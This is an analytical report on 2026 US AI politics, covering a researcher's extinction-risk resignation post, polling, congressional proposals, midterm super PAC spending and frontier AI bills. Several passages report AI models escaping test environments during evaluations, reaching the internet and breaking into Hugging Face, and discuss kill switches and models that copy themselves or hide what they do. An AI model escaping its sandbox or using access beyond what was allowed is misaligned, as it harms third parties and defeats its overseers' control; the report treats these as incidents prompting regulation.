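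Public concern had more influence on what the federal proposals left to the states. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a plan for a national AI law. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* lists child protection as one of the plan's seven areas. The plan would also have let states keep their zoning powers over AI infrastructure, including data centres. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House draft that would have suspended state rules on developing AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI products.

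These proposals largely spared state rules on the harms voters knew best but put the rules most relevant to catastrophe at risk. There is a legal case for that division, because zoning is traditionally local and frontier models are sold in every state. It was also politically safer, because a member of Congress who cancelled a chatbot law would have to face parents like Garcia, while few voters would notice if companies no longer had to publish safety frameworks.

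Congress had not overridden any state AI law by the end of August 2026. A bill based on the June draft was introduced in the House on 23 July, with preemption narrowed after critics called the first version too broad (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). California's law remained in force, and New York's and Illinois's were due to take effect in January. Davis Wright Tremaine described the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same frontier models nationwide.

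## The resignation post of September 2026 and its effect on opinion and Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic over the danger that AI could kill everyone. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action. The post clearly changed what lawmakers talked about, but there is much less evidence that it changed what the public believed. None of the safety bills that members promoted that month became law before the November election.

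### From X to television and TMZ

Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on its GPT-4o model, and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In his post he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He also wrote that the people who make these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is over.

The press helped from the beginning. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) points out that Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted. By Wednesday he had a Wikipedia article, and he soon spoke to *Wired*, *Time* and the television presenter Anderson Cooper. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he said that AI development didn't look very different from *The Terminator*, which reporters had also brought up when Stephen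 Hawking warned about AI in 2014.

The celebrity news site TMZ ran at least three stories by Friday, and two of its summaries turned Coxon's statement about what researchers think is possible into a prediction. Coxon had said that AI "could" kill everyone. In its summary of *A.I. Researcher Quits Job Over Fears Robots Will Wipe Out The Human Race* (2026), TMZ wrote that he was quitting because companies were building systems that "will spin out of control and destroy humanity". Its summary of *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026), about the Cooper interview, was calmer and said readers didn't have to worry yet. Two days later, TMZ promised in *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human Race* (2026) to reveal "just how much time we have left".

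The post passed 150 million views that week, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Lichtenberg compares it with two earlier resignation posts. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", got about 1 million in 48 hours. These figures are better for comparing posts than for estimating how many American voters read one, because X counts a view each time a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and many users live outside the United States.

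Many people called Coxon a whistleblower, though he revealed no secret. He said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would because companies in a race have to cut corners. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that a resignation "in conscience" leads the public to conclude that managers are hiding a risk. In this case, the managers had been describing the risk publicly for years, and Coxon told *Time* that people only had to look at what the chief executives had said.

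### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team working on alignment science (making AI systems do what people intend), replied on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, who was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that week, warned that people could lose control of AI very soon and that most people could die.

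A company can dismiss a departing employee as disgruntled or ill-informed more easily than it can dismiss the head of its own alignment team. The researchers' support confirmed Coxon's most quoted claim, which was about what AI researchers believe, but it is weaker evidence that they are right. People who work together and read each other's posts can share a mistake, and some specialists disagreed. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, said he knew of no realistic way for AI to kill every human. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warnings a "doom loop", although the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and had its own reasons to belittle the company's staff.

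The 10% figure also meant different things to different readers. Axios explains that people inside a laboratory may use it as shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology, while passengers who heard it from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane. Even if the number were only a guess, a one-in-ten chance of a crash would be a strong reason not to fly.

Some people took Hubinger's reply as marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon gave up money by resigning two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. The warnings also led David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, to say the offering should be paused until somebody had investigated Coxon's claims. That reaction counts against the marketing explanation, but some buyers might still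 find a frighteningly powerful product attractive.

### Possible reasons for the post's reach

Most of the conditions that might explain the post's reach already existed in July. That month an open letter urged Washington to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people at the leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, and the number of signatures later rose to about 1,400. The signatories had far more authority than the researcher who wrote the post, who had spent four months at Anthropic. Yet Lichtenberg found that neither the letter nor any earlier resignation had produced such an immediate response from both parties.

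Lichtenberg attributes much of the post's success to the backlash against data centres, which did not exist when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023. A Reuters/Ipsos poll shortly before Coxon's post found that 64% did not think building data centres rapidly was a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. People who resented the industry had a reason to share a post that accused it of recklessness. But a majority already opposed local data centres in March, and the July letter reached the same resentful public. The backlash may therefore help explain why Coxon's post did better than Leike's, but not why it did better than the letter.

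Coxon told *Wired* that it was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to recent cases of AI models escaping from their test environments. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped during an evaluation, connected to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Anthropic reported a similar incident. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) describes thousands of autonomous agents escaping from OpenAI, while Lichtenberg mentions two models escaping before the July letter. If both describe the same incident, both counts could be right, because a company can run many copies of one model.

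Hinton and Leike had no comparable incident to cite. Birkland strictly defines a focusing event as sudden and unpredictable, and the incidents fit that definition better than a social media post does. They probably best explain why lawmakers took the warning seriously. They explain its reach less well, because at least one escape had also happened before the July letter.

The endorsements set Coxon's resignation apart from Leike's and Sharma's. The July letter may have made those endorsements possible, since someone who has already signed a public warning with a thousand colleagues risks less by agreeing with another. But Hubinger was replying to a post that had already caught people's attention, so his reply can explain only the later part of its spread. The form of Coxon's message probably mattered as well. Unlike a petition about pacing tools, it had one named person, a financial sacrifice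 and a sentence that anyone could repeat.

Chance could account for much of the remaining difference, because small differences in sharing can have an enormous effect on reach. Suppose that 500,000 people see a post first, and that each viewer's likes, replies and reposts bring it to r new viewers on average. If r is below 1, then

total views = 500,000 / (1 − r)

With r at 0.5, Coxon's post gets 1 million views, about as many as Sharma's. An r of 0.918 gives Leike's 6.1 million, and 0.9967 gives Coxon's 150 million. The starting audience is invented, and real posts don't spread at a constant rate, but on these assumptions Coxon's post needed only about 9% more sharing than Leike's to get 25 times as many views. Hubinger's reply or a celebrity's repost could have made that difference. The post alarmed the singer Sheryl Crow, among others. Lichtenberg rightly concludes that Coxon's huge audience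 doesn't make his claim more credible than Hinton's.

### Opinion polls before and after

Most of the alarming polls that followed can't show whether the post changed anyone's mind, because their questions hadn't been asked before 8 September. The most relevant repeated question is YouGov's on how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults this question on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Of these, 19% gave the most worried answer and 27% the second most worried, 46% in total. MarketingProfs reported that the total had fallen to 36% by late 2024. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. Concern could therefore rise or fall by several points without a post like Coxon's, though sampling error accounts for some of the movement, since samples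 of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of around 4 points.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If moderates were somewhere in between, about half of all Americans were concerned in September 2026, more than in June 2025 but only slightly more than in April 2023.

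This series can't isolate the effect of the post either. Fifteen months passed between the June 2025 and September 2026 readings, and in that time the data-centre backlash began, models broke into outside systems and President Trump sided openly with faster AI development. Any of these could have worried liberals more than conservatives. A March 2026 YouGov survey, which found 41% concerned about the end of the human race, doesn't reliably fill the gap because its question was about "a technology" rather than AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

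A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a 2023 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that asking people how concerned they are probably biases the answers. If so, all the percentages may be too high. But the bias should be about the same each time, so it matters much less for the trend.

Answers to two broader poll questions suggest that attitudes to AI had soured before Coxon resigned. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in the poll published on 30 September, three weeks after the post. The two-point fall is well within the margin of error, and the poll could also have missed a small rise. The Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about the growing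 use of AI, and the share saying they are has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. Its latest reading is from June 2026, so it could reflect any effect of the earlier warnings but not of Coxon's.

| Repeated question | 2023–24 | 2025 | January–August 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46%, then 36% | 37%, then 43% | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
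| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | – | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52%, then 51% | 50% | 52% | – |

The harm-or-good question may be too broad to detect a change in fear of extinction. Someone can come to believe that AI might kill everyone in 2035 and still expect it to be useful at work in the meantime. The flat result makes a general turn against AI unlikely, but it is weak evidence about whether fear of extinction changed.

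In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival. This is not evidence of such a change, because there is no comparable earlier result. Quinnipiac's March poll found 80% concerned, but it asked about AI in general. YouGov's 43% from June 2025 came from a question about AI ending the human race, which is much harder to agree with. Comparing the September figure with these would wrongly suggest that concern fell by seven points or rose by thirty. The share who were *very* concerned was 38% in both Quinnipiac polls, but the match is a coincidence because the questions were different.

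Other polls that month were also single measurements. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which puts the share at about two-thirds, may well describe the same poll. A reader who saw all three headlines could easily have taken them for separate findings.

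Support for slowing AI development seems to have been broad, though its size depended on the question. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought so in a poll for the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, published on 8 October. The second poll covered all adults, not just voters, and came from a different pollster, so the 14-point difference is not evidence that opinion changed in three weeks. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety.

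*AI Toplines* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, provides a possible baseline from before the post. The institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its forced-choice questions asked people to pick from positions the institute had chosen, and they don't measure the same thing as a scale of concern. The June results would be useful mainly if the institute asked exactly the same questions again.

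The priority voters gave AI, which matters more to legislators, probably changed less than the headlines implied. In Jain's June poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. Repeating that question in late September would have been the best test of the post's political effect. In the polls taken before the midterms, voters still ranked other issues above AI, and Ortutay and Sanders add that few Americans thought either party was better at handling it.

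### Two weeks in Congress

Lawmakers reacted much faster than the public did in polls. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had asked for urgent action by 11 September. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours.

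Most of the proposals were bills that members of Congress already had, because they had no time to design new policy after the post went viral. This is close to what Cairney's account of policy windows predicts.

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Before the post |
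| Kill switch | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a way for humans to shut down powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Before the post |
| Federal testing | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control | Before the post |
| Pause | Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Announced that week |
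| Select committee | Ruben Gallego (D), Ted Lieu (D) | Create a bipartisan committee devoted to AI | Floated that week |

The post gave these sponsors a reason to demand a vote. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent break-ins by AI agents had removed any "lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Their letter relied on these incidents, which sceptical colleagues could check, rather than on estimates of the chance of extinction.

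Solender notes that Congress now tends to cooperate across party lines after crises, and cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022, which passed after the Capitol riot and during the pandemic. These examples support the pattern less than they seem to, because the gun law followed a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, and members of both parties had wanted to spend more on roads for years. A crisis seems to help a bill most when the bill addresses that crisis or a deal is already close.

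The select committee appealed even to people who thought Coxon was wrong. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them, but supported a select committee because it would save other members' staff the work of learning about AI. Some members objected that it would compete with existing committees for jurisdiction. This is a real difficulty because AI affects security, energy, jobs and consumer protection, which each have their own committees.

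The Republican leaders of both chambers did not treat the matter as urgent. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the election. Speaker Mike Johnson said that an emergency session would make the United States lose the race with China and that companies could "self-police". He used floor time that week for the bill on data centres' electricity costs. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but would not promise that it would advance. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on 15 September, a week after the post.

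President Trump called the danger of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them. Many Republicans also suspected that the companies wanted money or protection from competitors, and Sacks's demand about the share offering reflects the same distrust. The suspicion is reasonable, as it was about Altman's licensing proposal in 2023, but it is a better reason to write the rules carefully than to have none, especially since Johnson's alternative was to let the companies regulate themselves.

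Trump added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Critics on the left also thought existing law mattered, but they complained that officials were ignoring it. Common Dreams reported accusations of "corruption" in the industry alongside its poll figures. Breaking into another company's computers is already a federal crime, which raises the question of what prosecutors and regulators did about Hugging Face. However, the main computer-crime law requires a person to have acted intentionally, which is hard to show when a model goes somewhere its developers didn't send it. Enforcing existing law would help with some AI harms but leave a gap in the kind of case that had alarmed Congress.

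Democrats also disagreed among themselves. Sanders wanted a pause, and others wanted safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Senator Maria Cantwell opposed a weak federal standard that would override state laws, as the FRONTIER Act might. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said Congress should "act urgently" and promised to make AI a priority. Many House Democrats were already talking about what they would do in 2027 if they won the election.

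### Room for regulation in September 2026

Coxon's post put catastrophic AI risk on the agenda of many individual members of Congress, but only partly on the agenda of Congress as a whole. It prompted letters, speeches and a demand by the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, for a classified briefing, but it did not get any safety bill onto the House floor. In Kingdon's terms, members had recognised a problem and had policies ready, but the politics were unfavourable. The president was opposed, the leaders were guarding limited floor time, and members wanted to go home and campaign.

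The post may have made a majority slightly harder to form, despite the bipartisan letters. Any bill still needed Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Liberals and conservatives also disagreed about the risk of extinction in a way they had not in 2023. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tested messages about AI in August, found that warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Coxon and Hubinger were different messengers, but they came from the same companies, so conservatives may have found them unconvincing too.

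More encouragingly, the same research found that respondents supported all six policies Engagious tested, including a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. A kill-switch law could therefore win a majority without conservatives accepting that AI might kill everyone. A sponsor could defend it as a sensible precaution for any powerful machine, and might do better by not mentioning extinction.

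Coxon had warned that competition pushes companies to build systems they can't control, and the proposals varied in how well they addressed that risk. Independent testing would help if somebody had the power to delay a model that failed. A kill switch would help against a model that misbehaves inside its developer's data centre, but less against one that has copied itself elsewhere or hidden what it is doing. The FRONTIER Act would make companies' plans public but might not slow the competition between them. A pause would address that competition most directly, but it is the hardest to pass and would need some agreement with China to be fully effective. Nearly all of these measures would do little about jobs or electricity bills, which the public had worried about first.

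Congress passed no law in response. The proposed select committee might have been the most lasting result, because a committee with its own staff keeps working on a subject after the public loses interest. But its supporters needed Democrats to win the House, and Jeffries had not decided whether to create it.

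## The 2026 elections and the frontier AI bills that followed

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Within about a month, members had proposed the strongest frontier AI bills yet. AI was unusually prominent in the campaign, but it probably didn't decide which party won.

### Money from both sides of the AI debate

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The richest was the Leading the Future network, which wants a single federal law in place of state AI laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, who gave another $25 million. The network was copying the cryptocurrency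 industry, which spent over $130 million in 2024 and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown (NOTUS, *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*).

Its main opponent was Public First Action, a non-profit led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that the non-profit had raised $80 million by June, including $40 million from Anthropic. It worked through two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from the non-profit in one quarter. Because such non-profits don't have to name their donors, voters couldn't fully trace that money. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned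 against candidates they considered too close to the AI industry.

The industry side spent more at first. An April snapshot of the spending tracker run by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, put its spending at $8.15 million and the pro-safety side's at $3.56 million. By 6 November the pro-safety side had spent $44.4 million and the industry side $27.9 million, though Leading the Future was keeping more than $20 million for 2028. The spending totals cover only federal races. Jenkins cites a report that groups funded by Meta were prepared to spend $65 million on candidates for state office.

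The labels "industry" and "safety" oversimplify the donors' interests. In October *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic, the largest known donor to Public First Action, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

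By August the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, had catalogued more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs. Its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. The super PACs evidently thought other subjects would win more votes. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending was partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to fear sponsoring AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First Action wanted them to know they would have help.

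### New York's 12th district

Leading the Future first targeted Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. The group began advertising against him in late 2025 and spent about $8 million in all. Pro-safety groups spent almost $19 million supporting him, $13 million of it from Jobs and Democracy. In the June 2026 Democratic primary, he came a close second to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and supported a pause on building data centres.

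Some people think the attack on Bores backfired. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). Jenkins also writes that the spending made the primary national news and raised Bores's profile.

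The poll figures are weak evidence of a backlash. Little-known candidates often start in single digits in a crowded primary, and $19 million of favourable advertising would help almost anyone. Encode AI also favours regulation, so Calvin had a reason to tell the story this way. But the industry's $8 million attack probably attracted some of the $19 million, because one of Public First's aims was to show candidates that they could take on AI policy without being destroyed, and Bores was the obvious person to defend. The fight between the two sides also attracted reporters.

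That made AI more prominent among donors, journalists and politicians, but there is much less evidence that it made voters care more. Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so his victory is weak evidence of whether AI helped or hurt candidates. Leading the Future defeated its target but got a congressman with much the same policies. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not be "taking my cues" from either big AI company. In the same week, Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House had fought, won his race for the state senate after campaigning against AI money.

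### The November results

Democrats had 256 House seats to Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. They also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to Franzen's *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026).

Local votes on data centres were the clearest victory for opponents of the industry. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, with almost 20 of the measures in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results overstate national hostility, because people usually organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong. But unlike Senate elections, these were votes on the issue itself.

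Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races that Gage lists, including a South Carolina Senate race where it spent at least $3.2 million. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed eleven candidates in total, counting those opposed by both groups twice, and all of them lost. Most were Republicans in a very bad year for the party, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the wave against Republicans.

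Public First's results help separate the effect of party from the effect of a candidate's position on AI, because it supported candidates from both parties for the same reason. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, but its Republicans mostly lost. In Florida's 25th district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future won, while the Republican backed by Public First lost. If support for AI safety had been decisive, Public First's Republicans should have done better. Party seems to have mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI.

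### Votes moved by AI

Polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered. In an October *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centres mattered most to their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. But in NBC's exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

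These results can all be right. Exit poll respondents were asked about AI by name and could pick as many major factors as they liked, whereas respondents to the first two polls had to choose one. A lifelong Democrat who was angry about a data centre could truthfully call AI a major factor even if she would have voted the same way without the data centre. None of the three questions measured how many people AI caused to switch parties or to turn out.

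Campaigns behaved as if AI mattered. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, found that technology and AI ranked sixth among subjects in Democratic advertising spending, just ahead of crime. The party's House campaign committee suggested messages on AI and data centres to its allies in almost half of the battleground races, and these messages often attacked Republicans over tax breaks for developers. One advertisement in Montana showed the researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a *Semafor* report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

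The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories "at least partly" to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagreed, writing the morning after the vote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes except in certain local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale thought many factors had driven the results, but that AI had gained a prominence it lacked in earlier elections because both Republicans and Democrats talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

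The size of the victory favours Hashim's reading. Democrats won 256 House seats and needed 218 for a majority, so they would have had to lose 39 of those seats to lose control. In the Senate, where a Republican vice president breaks ties, they would have had to lose five. AI is very unlikely to have decided that many races when so few voters put it first. But it could easily have decided a handful, because if 1% of voters switch from one party to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by two percentage points, which is enough to settle a close race. Even one extra Senate seat matters for legislation, because a bill then needs one fewer Republican vote.

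The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, and Hashim thought a strong frontier AI bill would pass in the first few months of 2027. WilmerHale sells advice to companies under investigation, so it had a reason to stress the risk of investigations, but Representative Greg Casar had already said that a Democratic House would call in the heads of AI companies. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, were less confident about legislation, because the party had won with a wide range of candidates who agreed on little.

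### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

By 4 December there were three serious proposals. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which gives a start date only for SAFE. The last row is instead a judgment based on the duties described there.

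| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Trigger | Developing frontier models; duties in the July version grew with the developer's size | Releasing an advanced model | Using a model inside the company or releasing it |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
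| Regulator's powers | Can block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Must approve a model before release | Sets safety standards, can block models and limit the pace of development |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Start | – | – | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| Help with present harms | Little | Little | Some, through liability |

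The timing of required tests matters because of the incidents that had alarmed Congress in September. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. SAFE would do better by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally, but even that might not have prevented the break-in, since the company was testing the models when they escaped. Government evaluators on the premises might at least have heard about it sooner.

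SAFE also responds most directly to the competition that Jacob Coxon warned about when he resigned from Anthropic. The regulator could limit how quickly companies' models grow more capable, or what goes into developing them. Such limits would be hard to write because there is no agreed unit for capability, and computing power, which an official can check, is only a rough guide to it. The regulator could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

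SAFE would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation. This would partly fill the gap left by the main computer-crime law, which covers only intentional acts. The rule might also help some victims of fraud or other present harms, depending on how Congress defines an unintended action.

The 18-month delay is SAFE's most obvious weakness. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of its duties would start in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election. Hashim and colleagues call this a "very, very long wait" at the current pace of AI progress. But writing standards and hiring qualified evaluators take time, and a rushed rule may address the risk poorly. The emergency power to halt a model is a sensible stopgap, but an official would have to recognise the danger without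 the tests the rest of the bill provides for.

### The retreat from preemption

According to Policy Gradients, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and the disclosure of risks from frontier models. The bill came from a longer June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden more state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered that draft the best federal framework on frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws.

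Organised groups and the election explain this better than public fear does, since few voters follow the preemption debate. On 16 September, eight days after Coxon's post, a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that left states free to go further, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The Democratic victory then reduced the need to offer Republicans preemption in return for their votes. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, also wanted to leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

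Preemption could still return. Any bill needs Republican votes in the Senate, and the industry and the White House have wanted a single national rule above all.

### Child safety, jobs and data centres after September

The legislative record only partly fits the claim that warnings of catastrophe crowd out legislation on present harms. If that claim is right, bills on children, jobs and data centres should have lost ground after September while frontier bills advanced.

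The June draft covered both kinds of risk. DLA Piper's *US Federal* lists provisions on workforce training, fraud and the energy efficiency of data centres alongside the rules for frontier models. When Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, they kept only the part on frontier models, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains. The leading bill therefore left out the provisions on present harms, which looks like crowding out. But the bill was introduced almost seven weeks before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused the omission. Splitting up a 269-page draft is also an ordinary way to get part of it passed, and sponsors could introduce the rest separately.

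The September letter is better evidence of a change in priorities. Its signatories included Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, and the Institute for Family Studies. They called binding standards for advanced AI the minimum they expected, and mentioned extra safety rules for children's chatbots only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". A year earlier, one might have expected such groups to put chatbots first. However, the letter was about frontier AI, and its signatories could still lobby separately for a chatbot bill.

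The order was reversed on the House floor, where the bill on data centres' electricity costs got a vote in September and no frontier bill did. Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026) that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches as waiting in committee. Data-centre and frontier bills had both stalled, so neither kind can have taken the other's place in law.

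By then, committees were spending time on a different AI issue. In the first week of December, members of both chambers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether the company's chips had reached China, and they planned more hearings. The chip scandal probably competed with the safety bills for attention more directly than child safety did, because it involved the same department, Commerce, and many of the same members.

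A stronger test will come if the new Congress has floor time for one large AI bill. None of the three proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, contains rules on companion chatbots or layoffs. If Congress passed one of them unchanged and then moved to another subject, that would support the critics' 2023 warning that talk of extinction would distract legislators. But if party leaders added a chatbot bill to win more votes, fear of catastrophe would have helped pass a law on a present harm.

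### Sixty senators and a signature

With 55 Democrats in the Senate, a bill would need five Republican votes to reach 60, if every Democrat supports it. Hashim expected 56 Democratic seats, so he counted on needing only four Republicans, and he thought the scale of their party's defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy President Trump.

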